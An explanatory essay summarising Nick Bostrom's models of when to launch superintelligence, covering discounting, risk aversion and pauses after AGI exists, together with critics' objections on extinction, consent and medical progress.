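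If life after a launch is also better, people have a reason to want it sooner. Bostrom measures this in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year by how good it is. If later years are twice as good, launching immediately is again the best choice at a starting risk of 20%. But with risk falling by 10% a year and 3% discounting, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%, because waiting would still improve the chance of reaching it. A higher discount rate also now shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it, since impatient people dislike waiting for the better life. At a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 7.7 years with a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years with a rate of 5%.

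Risk aversion lengthens the wait further. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so Bostrom gives each extra QALY less value than the one before, at a rate he takes from health economics. This aversion is mild enough that someone with these preferences would still accept the coin flip if winning meant a little over two and a half times as many discounted QALYs. People who would refuse that offer should wait longer than the times in the table.

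The lower death rate makes less difference once the model includes these considerations. With discounting and life twice as good after launch, lowering the death rate from 2.5% to 0.76% lengthens the best wait from zero to 2.4 years if the starting risk is 20%, and from 6.7 to 11 years if it is 50%. The case for speed in this version depends less on how many people die during a delay than it did in the simpler model, and more on impatience for the better life after launch.

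Bostrom gives no figures for his last ethical adjustment, giving priority to the worst off, but he expects it to shorten the wait. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them can't wait for a safer one. He allows that someone who regards seventy years as a full life should favor a significantly longer wait, since the young would then have the most to lose. He replies that extra years seem worth little in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show how their claims compare with a child's.

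### A pause once AGI exists

In the models so far, a launch is possible today and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom next separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it. He expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the real system and get its help, then slow down as they run out of easier problems. In his scenarios the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year, which together cut it roughly in half. It then falls at 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and at 2% a year after that.

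If AGI were available today and the five middle years brought progress of 5% a year, the best pause would be 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Bostrom assumes that progress slows at exactly these two points, so the length of the pause depends heavily on how long he assumes the burst will last. A longer burst would justify a longer pause, at least for a starting risk of 50%.

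Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the work that leads to AGI. Suppose that AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, with safety work cutting the risk by 5% a year until then. If the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. If it is 95%, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another five. Bostrom accounts for the safety work lost in the skipped years, but assumes that hurrying does no other damage, such as making engineers more careless.

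With safety tests, the length of the pause can depend on what researchers find. Bostrom assumes that the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing. Such tests can reveal a very risky system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Depending on the scenario, testing makes the average wait up to two years shorter or nearly two years longer than the best fixed pause. In one scenario, it lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The benefit depends on decision-makers being willing to stop when a system fails.

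Better medicine would reduce deaths during a pause, so a longer pause would make sense. If mortality fell to 0.07% a year as soon as AGI existed, the best pause with a 50% starting risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 in the scenario where AGI is available today. Halving the discount rate as well would make it almost 15 years. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to pursue medical research without superintelligence. But Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would save many lives quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to spread. He thinks such systems are more likely to raise mortality at first, through new bioweapons or a major war. If the death rate doubled, the best pause with a 20% starting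 risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully, when a brief pause could do the most good. The king in the fable does much the same, except that he could try again if he missed.

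A real pause could go wrong in ways that the formulas leave out, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Badly written rules could burden researchers with paperwork without making AI safer. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative countries, or military programmes exempt from the ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. Enforcing a ban might require a powerful surveillance state, and a temporary ban might become permanent. People may decide that today is too soon whenever the launch date arrives, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He also notes that a failed campaign for a pause could still bring more money for safety research. He assigns no probabilities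 to these outcomes and gives no matching list of ways hurrying could backfire.

The dangers depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which would barely cover the first burst of safety work in his scenarios. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy or military control. A worldwide ban could stop development from moving to other countries, but would be the hardest to lift. He sees some promise in a more limited deal, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

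Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", because nobody can simply choose the date of a launch and any attempt to change it will have other effects.

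## Objections to the 2026 calculation, and the answers

Few of Bostrom's critics dispute his algebra. A reader who rebuilt the basic model found one wrong figure in Bostrom's table. When a 95% risk falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, not 14.3. The same reader worried that if only the living count, the same delay would be best again every year, and the launch would never come. That worry is mistaken because the risk falls during the delay, which shortens the remaining wait. The serious disputes are about what Bostrom counts and who gets to decide.

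### Indifference to extinction

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, objects to the person-affecting view. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that the choice of ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer". He argues that if humanity may take any risk to make people now alive immortal, and only AI can do that, then of course it should take the risk. He adds that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for a small chance of living forever, and would probably have driven humanity to extinction.

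The first charge is overstated, because someone who counts only the living still has to decide when to launch, and Bostrom's answers range from immediately to never. The argument about earlier generations is harder to answer. In Bostrom's basic model, launching at a risk of about 19% is often the best choice. If each of ten past generations had taken a 19% risk of extinction for its own benefit, humanity would have had about a one in eight chance of surviving to the present. On a person-affecting view, the people who were never born would have lost nothing, which is consistent but which many people will find hard to believe.

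Bostrom replies that he doesn't claim the view is correct, and that his title makes clear the paper is about existing people. He thinks the view may be one part of a more plausible ethics, so its implications are worth working out. He also argues that governments give unborn people little weight. Habryka had cited rules meant to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, but Bostrom answers that governments spend far less on such things than on amenities for current citizens, and often leave future generations with large debts.

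Habryka grants that governments favor the living, but says this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He imagines that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives out a happy life. He says almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet by the paper's standard it wouldn't be one. Habryka's argument is stronger. Bostrom's examples show that people discount the future, which is a reason to give it less weight, but not to ignore it.

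The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit makes an objection that applies even if unborn people don't count. Living people want their children to have happy lives, they want the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. A count of QALYs leaves out these wishes. Bostrom agrees that people have them, but he argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since a grandmother may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake while they want an early launch for hers. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world. But he leaves the wish for humanity to continue to the companion analysis, which he may never write. Kulveit's objection stands because existing people have that wish, so it belongs in a calculation about existing people.

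Its effect depends on how strong the wish is. One defender of the paper thinks people care mainly about themselves and their living relatives. He cites falling birth rates, politics that deals almost entirely with the living, and a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Birth rates are poor evidence, because someone who wants no children may still want other people to have them, but the survey is better evidence.

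Schubert and colleagues asked 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British student samples to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants then judged which was worse, going from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to everyone. In the basic version, only about 23% chose the second step, so most people didn't find extinction uniquely bad.

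This helps the defender less than he suggests. Participants did think that humanity should prevent extinction, and their answers changed a lot with the details. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, which is close to Habryka's example. It reached about 77% when survival would lead to a utopian future, much like the one Bostrom's case for superintelligence depends on. The researchers also didn't ask what risk of extinction people would accept in return for a longer life, which is what the calculation needs.

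### Footnote 21

Bostrom mostly treats a failed launch as one that kills everyone, but in footnote 21 he says that catastrophe risk could instead mean the expected share of the population that dies. The critic who rebuilt the basic model objected that if it is worth taking a 97% risk of extinction so that people can live for 1,400 years, it should also be worth killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live that long.

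The sums are identical because an average doesn't depend on how the deaths are grouped. Suppose that a lottery chooses the survivors. Each person then has a 3% chance of 1,400 years, and so an expectation of

0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years,

slightly more than the 40 they have now. Each person also has a 3% chance of 1,400 years if everyone takes the gamble together. In both cases the expected number of survivors is about 246 million. The critic argues that the gamble is actually worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, since after the lottery the survivors could have children and rebuild. So if the lottery is monstrous, he concludes, the gamble must be too.

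Bostrom answers that the 97% comes from his simplest model, and that his later models take more into account. The critic replies that the objection also works at lower risks. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the basic model favors launching when the risk is still 32%, and a lottery that killed 32% of humanity would be an atrocity. Bostrom's better answer is that there may be reasons to object to actively killing people that don't apply to letting a technology develop, even when the expected results are the same. A lottery would also leave some people with 1,400 years of life and others with nothing, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

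These differences are real. Governments build roads knowing that some drivers will die on them, but nobody thinks this entitles them to shoot the same number of people. So the horror of the lottery doesn't necessarily apply to the gamble. But the example can keep the same numbers without the deliberate killing. Suppose a government that wanted everyone to survive made them all take a drug that killed a random 19% and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Some dying patients would gladly take it, but healthy people could reasonably object to being forced. The critic's argument shows that a gain in average life expectancy can't justify a launch by itself, though it doesn't show that every launch is as bad as a massacre.

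### Häggström on consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström made that objection before Bostrom's paper appeared. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, Häggström says, the leaders of AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

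He also warns against approving such risks one at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction for the benefits of AI, and calls this number his Faust parameter. If each new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Bostrom's calculation avoids this problem because it assumes a single launch, after which the danger is over. In practice, companies release one model after another, and may not know which one is dangerous.

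Häggström doesn't think that doctors' rules on informed consent can simply be extended to a whole population. Giving every person a veto would make any large engineering project impossible, but if people had no veto, he says, citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, the result should not be called informed consent. He asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" and calls Bostrom's silence on consent shockingly elitist. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, but he offers no survey as evidence.

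Bostrom gave a partial answer in his exchange with Kulveit. He said that the patient in his surgery comparison presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the risks can help whoever decides. He added that the outcome will probably depend on processes that are not morally ideal or fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way to push. Tan's *The Suicide Region* offers one reason to expect such processes. It models the race to AGI as a game in which each side gains by moving first, and uses the model to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that AI could cause a catastrophe.

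This answer defends the calculation but not a launch, because a heart patient can accept an operation only for himself, not for the whole ward. Commenters on the paper also disagreed about whether a delay harms the people who die during it. One said that stopping AI companies by law would be like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Another compared delay to a scientist retiring a year before finding a cure, which nobody would think of suing over. A legal ban is closer to the surgeon case, because it stops someone who is willing to help. But if the operation might kill everyone in the hospital, the other patients have good reason to stop the surgeon. Häggström's demand therefore still applies as a condition on launching, but voters would need something like Bostrom's numbers to decide.

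Häggström also complains about how people will use the paper. He calls the passage in which Bostrom limits himself to existing people a "deniability clause". He expects readers to take the paper as advice to hurry, and if anyone objects, Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one ethical view. Kulveit made the same prediction, and Bostrom replied "That is plausible", adding that he has no particular talent for staying on message. The complaint is fair as a criticism of the presentation, because Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence in his conclusion without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. But Häggström simplifies too. He stresses that Bostrom sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95% risk, although in the basic model this happens only if safety work achieves nothing, and he says little about the pause before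 deployment that Bostrom favors.

### If medicine improves first

Bostrom's case for haste also assumes that people will keep dying at about the present rate until superintelligence arrives. A critic in the comments pointed out that Bostrom tries many rates of safety progress but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will greatly extend life in the next 20 to 40 years. A defender replied that the paper covers this in its scenario of falling mortality. The critic answered that the scenario only shows what would follow if mortality fell, without estimating how likely that is. Bostrom accepts that a foreseeable breakthrough could justify waiting 50 years, so its probability ought to matter.

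The critic is right that the estimate is missing, and Bostrom conceded that he had no numbers to add. He said that longevity medicine had progressed slowly so far, but hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause as late as possible. Another alternative that Yudkowsky and Soares favor is preserving people's brains for later revival. Bostrom thinks existing methods have a decent chance of working, but that few people would use them.

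An estimate of the missing probability matters most to readers who think AI is very dangerous. In the scenario where AGI exists today and safety work soon slows to 5% a year, if mortality fell to 0.07%, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% but rise from 6.3 years to 18 for a starting risk of 80%.

In the basic model, medical gains far smaller than a cure for ageing matter even at moderate risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, halving the death rate from 2.5% to 1.25% lowers the risk above which waiting is worthwhile from 19% to 10%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait rises from eight months to over six and a half years. For this to happen, though, doctors would have to halve deaths soon and almost everywhere.

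### Money, years of life and future people

Economists had already studied how much extinction risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI. In a 2024 paper, Charles Jones of Stanford imagined a planner who decides how long to run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of wiping out humanity. People start out valuing a year of life at six times their yearly consumption, and this multiple rises as they get richer. The planner should switch the AI off when the multiple reaches 10, the ratio of growth to risk.

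If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of income is worth the same, the multiple after T years is 6 + 0.1T. It reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer but have faced a one in three chance of extinction. If the benefits of wealth diminish somewhat faster (a risk-aversion parameter of 2 instead of 1), the planner should stop after only four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. In that case even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of no more than 14%, because the benefit people can get from wealth has an upper limit.

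Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way, at least in Jones's model. If AI doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, a planner who didn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk for that alone. This is why Jones found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also cuts mortality, and why Bostrom's limits are so high. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would cure ageing and expects it mainly to make people richer should accept much less risk than Bostrom's tables suggest.

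Later work supports this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which the danger grows with the economy, so extinction is eventually certain and quadrupling the growth rate halves humanity's expected survival time. If the marginal benefit of wealth falls faster than under logarithmic utility, the planner should accept very little risk, however fast the economy grows. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended Jones's model to let the planner pause AI for safety work. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code and revealed further cases in which pausing is best.

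Damon Binder's 2021 model is closer to Bostrom's. Binder ignores individual deaths and asks only how to maximise humanity's chance of reaching a good future. If h is the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction, r is the rate at which safety work reduces the AI risk, and p is that risk, it is time to launch when

r × p = h × (1 − p).

Bostrom's condition is almost the same, but it uses a person's yearly chance of dying in place of h and adds a small credit for the year lived. With Binder's illustrative 0.1% for h, and safety work again cutting the AI risk by 10% a year, the launch should wait until that risk is about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, this takes 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. Nearly all of the difference comes from using the yearly risk of human extinction instead of a person's yearly risk of death.

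Anyone who gives future people some weight will end up between the two. In another comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the critic of footnote 21 supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20%, this moves the launch from eight months away to 11 years away, and the risk at launch falls to about 6%. But 10% is a large sacrifice here, because each person gives up 112 expected years.

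If each future person counts separately, a much smaller concern is enough. Häggström quotes Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, although he regards arguments from such numbers as an impractical detour. Suppose that each of them counts for one millionth as much as a living person. Together they then count as much as 10 billion living people, slightly more than the 8.2 billion alive now. If a successful launch would end all deaths, a year's delay loses 62 million lives, and it breaks even when it cuts the risk of extinction by

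62 million ÷ (8.2 billion + 10 billion) = 0.34 percentage points,

less than half of the 0.76 points needed when only living people count. If each future person counts for a thousandth, the figure falls to 0.0006 points.

This leaves out the chance that something else destroys humanity during the delay. At Binder's figure of 0.1% a year, each year of waiting has to cut the AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points to leave humanity's chance of survival unchanged. So even someone who cares mostly about future people should stop waiting once safety work cuts the risk by less than that each year.
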